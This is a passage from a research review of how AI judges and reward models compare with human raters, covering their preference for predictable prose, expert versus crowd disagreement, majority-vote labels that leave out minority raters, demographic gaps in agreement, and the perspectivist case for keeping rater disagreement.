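Among equally useful answers, only the first factor matters. If γ is 2, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. A reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences and supply the score, would have this effect even if its predictions were perfect, because the preference for typical text is in the data. An agreement test would not reveal this preference, since the raters share it.

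We might expect AI judges to acquire the preference too, since developers train them on similar data. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, from the base model onward, the model from each family wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

Training made the models' stories more predictable but hardly changed their judging. As measured by an outside model, the trained Zephyr models' stories were about 24% less surprising than the base model's, and the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising. When judges chose the better of two stories, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. The study used only ten writing prompts, so growth of up to about five points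 is still possible for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, so a judge could have this preference without getting it from this kind of training.

When judges were asked to pick the more *creative* story, one Zephyr judge preferred a story's words in random order to the story itself 87% of the time, and none of the other trained judges reliably preferred the intact story. This is a serious failure, but it hardly shows a preference for blandness.

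Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to produce stories that were less predictable but just as good, and failed. When they made the model's word choices more random, some stories contradicted themselves. The two researchers then read eight pairs blind and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that gives surprising text lower scores may therefore be responding to real flaws, as a careful reader would.

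### Answers that divide readers

Open-ended requests, such as for a motto or a metaphor, have many good answers, and people often disagree about which is best. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 AI responses to such requests, and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses. It compared the average ratings with the scores of four AI judges and six reward models, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the responses.

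All three kinds of score matched the human averages less well when the responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to responses that people like equally, and that training on those scores then pushes models toward one good answer at the expense of others. If so, the judge distinguishes too much between answers, which is the opposite of compressing scores toward the middle.

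Much of the drop would occur even if the judges made no larger errors on these responses, because correlations fall when items are more alike. Suppose a judge correlates at 0.6 with the true averages, and a researcher keeps only items whose true averages vary half as much. If the judge's random errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.35. It would also fall for a person held out of the panel. The reported results compare groups of responses, not judges with people, so they don't show that AI judges are worse than a typical rater here. They also don't show whether the judges chose the more conventional responses.

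*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that different models write much the same thing. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for metaphors about time and reported that the responses formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 newer models. River metaphors appeared in 80.5% of the responses, but the rest formed many small groups instead of a second cluster.

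Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the similarity threshold of 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs exceeded it even when they expressed different ideas, because they answered the same prompt. Some convergence remains after allowing for this, since the original study's pairs exceeded the threshold two to three times as often. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that some models' answers vary more than the human data they should match. A model that writes repetitively also doesn't necessarily prefer repetitive writing when it judges, as the OLMo-2 and Zephyr results show.

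### Stories, experts and ordinary readers

Fiction provides the most direct evidence that a judge can favour machine-like prose more than people do. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human raters and an AI judge scored each story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written it.

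| Quality | People's average, human stories | People's average, AI stories | Judge's average, human stories | Judge's average, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People found the AI and human stories about equally creative. The judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity and originality, so its scores can't distinguish between them on either quality. It rated AI stories significantly higher than human stories on all 11 qualities, while people did so only on authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail). On the human stories, the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and people's ratings was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

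The judge also tended to give lower scores to text that the same model predicted less well, even for originality and novelty. People showed the same tendency on most qualities, but only weakly. Nik Khah and Bahreini describe a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues that compared judges with people more directly and found that judges score predictable text higher than people do. Together, these results are good evidence that the judges tested prefer familiar prose more than people do. However, Tutone and colleagues used a single judge, and AI stories differ from human ones in more than predictability, so their study can't show which feature raised the judge's scores.

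Other benchmarks show how often judges disagree with readers, but not in which direction. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found that the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched people's choice between two stories 73% of the time, while reward models trained for the task reached 78%. On the subjective writing preferences in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), language models averaged 53.9% and reward models 58.2%, and accuracy varied greatly with genre. Choosing at random would score 50%, almost as high as the language models' average, so low accuracy isn't evidence that judges prefer bland writing.

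Direct comparisons with literary experts are scarcer and mostly older. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study in which scores from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 barely correlated with experts' assessments of stories. The experts' agreement with one another had a kappa of only 0.41. Those models are long out of date, and the survey also covers a 2026 study in which newer judges reached fair to moderate agreement with human raters on criteria drawn from narrative theory.

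Recent experiments show why the choice of raters matters so much for fiction. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers from master's programmes in creative writing compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from examples in a prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons. Lay judges preferred the AI writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes the same conflict across earlier studies and attributes it to readers weighting features of a text differently.

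A researcher who certified a judge against ordinary readers could therefore approve a preference that experts would reject. In a related experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated readers also favoured AI text for writing quality, but they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.08). The 28 trained readers agreed more, with a kappa of 0.41. Pooling the larger group's answers would produce a consensus label that few of its readers reliably share.

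Not all AI writing is bland by expert standards, though. After Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned the models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions 62% of the time. A judge that chose those passages over the human ones would agree with the experts.

Training on expert judgments can also change what a model rewards. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained a reward model on AI-written paragraphs that creative-writing students had edited, along with data from five award-winning authors. The reward model scored 50 human-written texts above the output of every language model in the comparison.

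## Whose judgments the consensus label leaves out

Literary experts and ordinary readers can produce different consensus labels for the same story. Even within one rater pool, a majority label leaves out the judgments of raters who were outvoted. How often a minority is outvoted can be calculated with simple probability.

### When a fifth of the pool objects

Suppose a fifth of the rater pool considers a chatbot reply harmful and everyone else considers it harmless. A researcher picks three raters at random and uses the majority label. That label is "harmful" only if at least two of the three belong to the objecting fifth:

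3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

With five raters, at least three have to belong to it, and the probability falls to 0.058.

| Raters per reply | At least one says "harmful" (20% of pool objects) | Majority says "harmful" (20% of pool objects) | Majority says "harmful" (40% of pool objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% | 35% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% | 32% |
| 7 | 79% | 3% | 29% |
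| 11 | 91% | 1% | 25% |

Researchers add raters because it makes labels more reliable, in that a second panel of 11 would almost always produce the same label. But a larger panel is also more likely to include someone who objects, and its label is less likely to reflect that objection.

A mean preserves more of the disagreement than a majority label does. If "harmful" counts as 1 and "harmless" as 0, an objection from one rater in five gives an average of 0.2, though it disappears if the researcher then applies a cutoff of 0.5. Means can also hide what people disagree about. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on five levels. The two groups have the same mean, but the men all chose the second or third level, while two of the women chose the lowest, one the middle and one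 the highest.

An AI judge can match almost every majority label and still repeatedly contradict the same group of people. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, everyone considers 900 harmless and 50 harmful. On the other 50, the same fifth of the rater pool says "harmful" and the rest say "harmless". A judge that follows the larger group labels all 50 harmless. If five raters drawn at random from the pool label each reply, the majority label is "harmful" for only about three of those 50, so the judge matches about 997 of the 1,000 labels. Yet it misses half of the 100 replies that the smaller group considers harmful.

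A judge that flagged all 100 would match only about 953 labels, so the test ranks the first judge higher. Similarly, simulated judges that followed the smaller group of raters usually failed the AltRA-Test.

The first judge would also score 99.7% if different people objected each time, for example because everyone in the pool misread such replies one time in five. Each person would then disagree with the judge on about 10 of the 50 replies, instead of a fifth of the people disagreeing on all 50. Once a researcher has pooled the ratings and dropped the raters' identities, nobody can tell these cases apart.

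Safety researchers still often certify AI judges by comparing them with majority votes. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority votes of human raters. GPT-4o matched 93.89% of the majority labels for harm severity, and the paper concludes that its judgment is "comparable to human experts". That percentage measures only how often GPT-4o agreed with the raters in the majority.

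*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that recruiting a more diverse pool doesn't solve the problem if the researcher still combines the answers into one label. If a group makes up 13% of the pool, about half of randomly chosen five-person panels include nobody from that group, and its members form a majority in fewer than 2%.

### The score of a perfect majority predictor

The best-known measurement of this effect predates today's AI judges. At the time, classifiers that detect toxic comments scored very well on benchmarks but made decisions that many users rejected. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) wanted to know how many people would agree with each decision, without counting careless mistakes as opinions.

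They define a rater's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times, with no memory of earlier answers. To estimate how often people depart from it, they used cases in which a dataset had put the same question to the same person twice. If a person gives the other answer with probability p on a yes-or-no question, two of that person's answers differ with probability:

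r = 2p(1 − p)

On comments that divided raters about 60 to 40, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives a p of about 0.18. If q is the share of raters who gave a certain answer, the share who hold it as their primary label is estimated as:

(q − p) / (1 − 2p)

The correction changes a 60/40 split to about 65/35, and any negative result counts as zero. Gordon and colleagues then scored classifiers against labels sampled from the corrected shares.

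They applied the method to 1.8 million online comments, each rated for toxicity by four to ten people. The usual score for this task, ROC AUC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a toxic comment above a non-toxic one, so guessing gives 0.5. One popular model scored 0.973 against the pooled labels but only 0.726 against the corrected individual ones. Even a classifier that always gave the majority label would score only 0.734, so a better model could hardly have scored higher.

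The hypothetical classifier would catch only 49% of individual "toxic" judgments. That means the majority disagreed about half the time when someone considered a comment toxic, and not by mistake.

Pooling leaves out far fewer judgments on some other tasks. A perfect majority predictor would agree with 99.7% of primary labels for identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, 91% for recognising objects in small images, 80% for rating adult content and 63% for judging whether climate articles were credible. Pooling does little harm on tasks with clear answers, but a lot on tasks like those that many AI judges now perform.

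### Who loses the vote

Pooling judgments would at least be fair if the majority outvoted every rater about equally often. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, tested whether it does by calculating each rater's kappa with the majority labels on eight tasks. Kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 raters who judged whether a comment expressed disgust, and for roughly a third of the 1,481 who judged whether texts were positive or negative. Agreement was more even across raters for joy. These kappas are, if anything, too high, because each rater's own answers counted toward the majority.

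For the positive-or-negative task, the researchers also knew the raters' backgrounds. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black raters had 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

Google researchers built DICES for studies like this, which need many ratings per item from people whose backgrounds are known. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had raters judge conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They removed 19 of the 123 raters from DICES-350, the part that Omar and colleagues used, for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. If a rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about possible harms, that counted as rating the conversation unsafe.

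Trust-and-safety experts, who write the guidelines for such ratings, had also labelled each conversation. Their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. On 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", while the reverse happened on 4%. A judge that reproduced the crowd's majority perfectly would label as safe about 105 of the 350 conversations that the experts considered unsafe. The crowd already had over 100 raters, so adding more would not have helped.

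The crowd may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with the experts. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, which studies the same kind of expert and crowd labels, argues against treating the experts' labels as ground truth. It finds that the disagreements follow patterns in the content of the conversations and in the reasons people give, so careless rating is unlikely to explain them all.

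### AI judges and demographic groups

In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had five language models rate the DICES-350 conversations. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the median rater and 0.72 for the average of three random raters. But its disagreements with the majority followed a pattern. GPT-4 rated as safe 27 conversations that most raters considered unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. GPT-4 was stricter than most raters about stereotypes and about chatbots that responded neutrally to hateful remarks.

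Movva and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4 agreed more with some demographic groups of raters than with others, because 112 raters across ten combinations of race and gender left the margins of error too wide. They also asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe, and its answers barely correlated with the real differences.

Larger datasets do show a gap between groups of raters. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 220,000 human ratings of offensive or hateful text from five datasets. On three of them, the models matched the consensus better than individual raters did. On all five, the models correlated better with White raters' averages than with Black raters' averages. No other difference between groups was consistent.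 For example, the models were closer to women on four datasets but to men on the fifth.

Some of the racial gap arises because the White average includes more ratings than the Black average. On one set of Reddit comments, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.67 with the White average and 0.42 with the Black average. Each comment had about nine ratings, roughly seven from White raters and one or two from Black raters, and an average of more ratings is easier to match. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, a judge that correlated equally with every rater, and at 0.42 with the Black average, would correlate at about 0.57 with the White average. That would account for more than half of the gap.

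Comparing models with individual ratings avoids this problem, but a smaller gap remains. The odds that a model gave exactly the same label as a Black rater were 7% lower than for a White rater, and 11% lower after Alipour and colleagues adjusted for other factors, such as how much people disagreed about each text.

In the most detailed recent measurement, Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open models rate offensiveness, politeness and intimacy in short texts. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the five possible answers with the answers of each demographic group. The models were closest to White and college-educated raters, and about equally close to men and women. For models with instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, the average gap between White and Black raters was equivalent to moving 19% of the ratings by one level. The gap shrank but didn't disappear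 when the researchers compared equal numbers of raters. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

Telling the judge whose view to take had mixed effects when Occhipinti and colleagues tried it with the instruction-tuned models. The judges' ratings moved slightly closer to those of White raters and men, but further from those of Black raters, Asian raters and women, so the average effect was close to zero. The harm was greatest on offensiveness, where asking a judge to answer as a Black woman moved its ratings further from those of Black women.

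Asking the judges for a group's view seems to have invoked a stereotype. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored offensiveness 0.052 above the overall mean, but asking for a Black rater's view raised the judges' scores by 0.080. Women scored only 0.003 above the mean, yet asking for a woman's view raised the scores by 0.039. Asian raters scored politeness below the mean, but asking for an Asian rater's view raised the judges' scores. The prompts often brought politeness scores closer to the group's, but mainly because the judges had been underrating politeness for everybody.

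A model trained on majority labels can also leave out some groups' judgments. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared models of what each demographic group considers unsafe with a model trained on the overall majority. It found that a model trained on majority labels would not learn to flag some samples that particular groups considered harmful. The majority-trained model's rules were closest to those of the largest groups in the data, which included White raters and people with college degrees.

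### Moral questions that divide people

Moral dilemmas show what judges do when no large majority exists. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each dilemma had about 32 human judgments on average. The researchers asked ten language models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the models with the share from people.

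The models gave each verdict in close to the same proportions as people did when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the proportions from OpenAI's models were off by about 34 percentage points on average. Drawing answers from a mix of different models reduced the error only to about 30 points. The models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

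Part of this pattern follows from how the error is calculated. A model that always gives the majority's answer has an error equal to the minority's share, which is near zero when people agree and near 50 points when they divide evenly. The larger error on divided dilemmas therefore shows that the models give one answer where people give two, not that they choose worse answers there. A judge that does this rules against the same side every time the question comes up.

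Other studies also find that overall agreement with people can hide differences. In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models share the public's overall preferences but apply them almost without exception, while people's answers are more mixed. The models' answers also match people's well in some languages and poorly in others. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of choices between patients, reports that models can look aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones.

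Matching verdicts can hide different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions, and found that the two groups systematically gave different reasons. In the Reddit dilemmas, the models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common values. A judge that reaches the majority's verdict for a narrower set of reasons may disagree with the majority in a new case where one of the missing reasons is decisive.

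### Experts, crowdworkers and stable rankings

The consensus label also depends on which pool of judges the researcher hires. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six AI models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each comparison. Judges from the same pool often disagreed (the two experts did so half the time), so the main analysis uses only the 2,885 comparisons on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other.

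The two pools still gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons. They named opposite winners on 9.2% of the comparisons, and in the remaining disagreements one pool called a tie. In a second dataset, a benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

These figures don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. The study has no control in which both pairs come from the same pool, and such pairs would also disagree. If 80% of a pool prefers one answer and 20% the other, two pairs that are each unanimous will pick opposite winners 11% of the time. So chance in who rated each item could produce a difference of this size. Either way, anyone who relies on a single label is relying on one that other raters might well have reversed.

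The six models ranked in the same order under both pools' labels. A ranking can stay the same when many verdicts change because it depends on averages. Suppose experts prefer model X to model Y in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and the crowd picks the opposite winner in 92 of the 1,000. If 46 of those changes favour X and 46 favour Y, X still wins 60% of the time, and a researcher who looks only at the ranking would not notice the changes.

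Changing the pool could also change the ranking. It moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha puts the chance of those two swapping places at 38%, and the chance of any change in the ranking at 28%. With more models in the same range of win rates, the gaps between them would be smaller, and the estimated chance of a change rises to 86% with ten models and nearly 100% with twenty. These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced and that their win rates shift independently, and they use data from only six models.

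An AI judge used for screening decides on one item at a time, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out for the people affected. A judge that wrongly blocks 46 replies and wrongly passes another 46 blocks at the right overall rate but makes 92 mistakes.

Jha also tested three open models as judges, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. All three agreed more with the crowd's labels than with the experts'.

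| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 |

So the same judge can look better or worse depending on whom the researcher hired to check it. The table covers only comparisons where a judge preferred the same response in either order. When Jha included the rest, as the study plan had specified for the main analysis, the differences fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Order mattered more than the pool did, with judges reversing their preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the responses swapped places.

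Why AI judges lean toward the crowd is unknown. Jha first attributed the lean to noise in the labels but withdrew that explanation because the effect was smallest in the most consistent judges. One untested explanation is that developers train models mostly on crowdworkers' preferences.

### How much of the dissent is error

Majority voting removes many of the mistakes people make when they misread questions, click the wrong button or get bored. If most dissent came from such mistakes, the consensus label would leave out little worth keeping.

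The corrections by Gordon and colleagues suggest that mistakes matter but don't account for most of the disagreement on toxicity. Across the toxicity dataset, people departed from their primary label about 12% of the time. At that rate, if 20% of raters object to a comment, only about 10% really hold that view. Yet removing the estimated mistakes raised the perfect majority predictor's score only from 0.697 to 0.734, or to 0.806 with a different method of estimating them, which left most of the shortfall from a perfect 1.0. On word meanings, by contrast, mistakes explained about three quarters of the small amount of disagreement.

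Mistakes may explain more than this on toxicity too. Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times. The correction closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy measured on single answers and accuracy measured on each person's most common answer.

A different objection, supported by strong evidence, is that demographic traits explain little of the disagreement. In the study by Alipour and colleagues, a statistical model that used race, gender and the choice of dataset explained only about 1.5% of the variation in whether a judge matched a rater (pseudo-R²). The figure rose to 21% when the model also included how contested each text was, how sensitive each rater was and a few similar factors. In the study by Prabhakaran and colleagues, race accounted for less than 1% of the differences in how well raters agreed with the majority. Movva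 and colleagues found that raters within a single group often differed in their agreement with GPT-4 as much as raters in the whole pool did.

But disagreement that doesn't follow demographic lines may not be random. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how particular people would rate texts on five subjective tasks. Giving the model each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, while giving it an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more. Adding the demographic details to the ID number made no real difference. Neither helped the model predict ratings by people whose ratings it had never seen.

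If people dissented at random, their past answers would not help predict their next one, and an ID number would be useless. The model must therefore have learned something stable about individuals. Part of what it learned may be habits, such as avoiding the top of the scale, rather than opinions about the texts. Still, the result is consistent with a judge failing the same people each time, except that those people don't share an obvious demographic trait.

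Checking a judge separately for each demographic group, as Omar and colleagues did on DICES-350, can therefore miss much of the consistent dissent. A judge could agree equally well with every group on average and still consistently disagree with the same fifth of the people in each group. Finding those people requires a dataset that records which rater gave which answer, and many datasets don't. Of the four preference datasets Jha examined, one had only one rater per conversation and another contained only pooled scores.

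## Perspectivism and the case for keeping disagreement

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement among raters can reflect valid differences, so researchers should keep it. Researchers who discard raters' individual answers have often regarded disagreement as a fault in the data. Perspectivism began in work on language data as a criticism of the answer keys that researchers use to train and test models, years before anyone used a language model as a judge.

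### From seven myths to a manifesto

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) lists seven "myths" that researchers assume about labelling data: that every example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help, that one rater per example is enough, that experts give better labels, that all examples are equally good, and that labels never go out of date.

Their evidence came from medical sentences. For each one, raters chose the relation it expressed between two highlighted terms, such as "treats" or "causes". One sentence states that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and all the raters chose "treats". Another explains that when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus, and some raters chose "treats" while others chose "prevents". A reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat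 typhus, but it doesn't say so directly. If both sentences get only the label "treats", nobody can tell from the data that the first is a much clearer example.

Aroyo and Welty therefore kept the vote counts. They measured a sentence's clarity by dividing the votes for its most popular relation by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. A sentence with unanimous votes scores 1, and one whose votes split 4, 4 and 3 scores 0.62. Unclear sentences count for less in training and testing, much as disputed items do in Human-Ceiling Agreement. The method preserves information about the sentence, but a rater who consistently reads such sentences differently still has little influence.

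On this task, medical experts did no better than crowdworkers. The experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences, and where they agreed, the crowd's most popular answer matched theirs 95% of the time. Experts often labelled a relation because they knew it to be true, even when the sentence didn't express it. That habit is a problem when the labels are meant to teach a program to read sentences, but it would help in checking whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe, so the finding doesn't justify replacing doctors with crowdworkers for safety checks.

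Later work focused less on unclear texts and more on people who see the same text differently. Valerio Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers should consider disagreement when they evaluate models, not only when they train them. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, describe the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, whose signatories recommend publishing datasets with every rater's labels. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing answers can't all be right.

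Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many labels for each item but may still combine them into one. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels when they train or test models. *Perspectivist Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, a survey, makes a similar distinction. By Cabitza and colleagues' definition, a researcher who certifies an AI judge against the majority vote of five people is already a weak perspectivist, so only strong perspectivism conflicts with that way of testing judges.

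### When one label isn't enough

The argument for strong perspectivism on a given task has three premises:

- Some items have more than one defensible answer.
- The differences between raters are stable, so similar people would disagree in the same way again.
- Knowing about the differences could change what someone does with the data.

Plank accepts a single truth for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a photo shows a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but not for whether a comment is toxic. Some tasks that look objective fall in between. In a study she cites on judging whether one sentence follows from another, at least 20% of the items had more than one plausible answer.

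On other tasks, people can reasonably disagree, but the disagreement doesn't matter for the decision, as when a team only needs restaurants' average ratings.

Medicine is a harder case for perspectivism, because a patient either has the condition or doesn't, so conflicting diagnoses can't all be right. Cabitza and colleagues nevertheless support perspectivism with a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 medical images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the cases. The disagreement is still worth keeping, because the majority may be wrong. Anyone who uses an AI judge to screen chatbot replies for dangerous advice has the same reason to keep disagreement, even on purely factual questions.

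Aroyo and Welty make the much stronger claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to agreement. The case for keeping disagreement doesn't need this claim and would be weaker with it. If agreement made an answer true, a single rater who noticed a dangerous dose could not be right when the rest of the panel missed it.

### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on disagreement in language data. It traces the disagreement to the text, the task and the raters, and separates systematic differences, which a model can learn, from random ones.

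Slips are random and common. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which people answered inconsistently around 25% of the time. By the formula of Gordon and colleagues, that means people depart from their usual answer to a yes-or-no question about 15% of the time. If five people hold exactly the same view of every item and each slips at that rate, at least one of them will appear to dissent on 56% of the items. The real figure is probably lower for clear items, since people contradict themselves most on borderline ones, but noise can easily be mistaken for a difference in perspective. Some disagreement is plainly noise, although Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in a review of research from 2020 to 2025, object to treating disagreement as "technical noise".

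Removing that noise without removing honest dissent is hard. Aroyo and Welty set aside the least clear sentences, then flagged workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures were more than 90% effective at finding poor workers. But this rule would also flag a careful worker whose view no other worker shares. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* recommends checks that don't depend on agreeing with others, such as asking people the same question twice, and also suggests control items on which no reasonable person would disagree.

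Unclear instructions produce disagreement that better instructions could remove. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* describes an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit broke a dress code and others judged whether it had the features that the code prohibits. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the prohibited features. If a rubric for chatbot replies doesn't specify whether to judge rule violations or identify features, some raters may do one and some the other.

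Stricter rules can also make raters agree without making the labels better. Aroyo and Welty give the example of a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the nation's capital. The official labeling guidelines assumed that locations don't change, so the correct label still placed her in the capital. Before collecting labels, a researcher needs to decide whether raters should apply a fixed standard, in which case disagreement means something has gone wrong, or give their own opinions, in which case disagreement may be the most useful result.

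Some items are ambiguous however good the instructions are. In one of Plank's examples, someone asks whether everything is OK and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent", which could mean yes or no. More context might settle which is meant, but more raters would only give a more precise measure of how raters disagree.

Differences in values or experience produce more regular disagreement than random slips do. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit that six people labelled for hate speech. Three were Muslim immigrants in the UK, and the other three formed a control group. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants had labelled the tweet hateful and the control group had not. Random slips would not produce this pattern, although three people can't show what Muslim immigrants in general think.

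### The same observations, different winners

Two raters can also notice the same things about two answers but prefer different ones because they weigh those things differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens among AI judges. In the study, 21 judges chose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. Each judge also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness, taking one attribute at a time and seeing the answers in both orders.

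Two judges that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons, and two that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9%. On one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the winner. All 19 rated the same answer as more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict rated the other as more insightful.

These averages exclude two judges that strongly favoured answers because of their position, and every comparison in which the verdict of either judge in a pair depended on the order of the answers. The excluded comparisons were probably the closest, so true agreement may be lower. With all 21 judges included, agreement between judges that chose different winners was 83.6%.

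Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute mattered to each judge, using a logistic regression:

probability of choosing answer A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which answer the judge rated higher on one attribute, each w is that attribute's weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. When the researchers split the data in half, each judge's weights were nearly the same in both halves (a reliability of at least 0.91). The weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. One of Google's Gemma models weighted following instructions above correctness, and another weighted empathy above correctness.

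The 86% average overstates how much judges agree on some of the attributes that matter most. Judges that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time. If two judges disagree about which answer is more accurate, at least one of them is normally wrong, so the disagreements about accuracy and correctness are not differences in taste.

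Weighting still explains part of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges had at least 20 attribute judgments in common and agreed on every one. The judges chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with about 26% in the whole collection. The lower rate suggests that differences in what judges notice also matter, though these cases may simply be easier.

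The evidence about people is limited. Seven raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on attributes 92.8% of the time, but they judged only 21 disputed cases, which the researchers had selected.

Changing how much weight a judge gives each attribute can change its verdicts, even if its observations stay the same. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments and fitted new weights to a set of reference labels, average agreement with the reference labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Whoever supplies the reference labels therefore decides how the judge should weigh correctness against empathy or detail, usually without saying so.

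### Three ways to train on disagreement

One of the Brexit tweets reads "It's an invasion of soldiers not a migration of refugees." Two of the six raters labelled it hateful and four did not, so the majority label is "not hateful". Strong perspectivists have several ways to train a model on all six answers.

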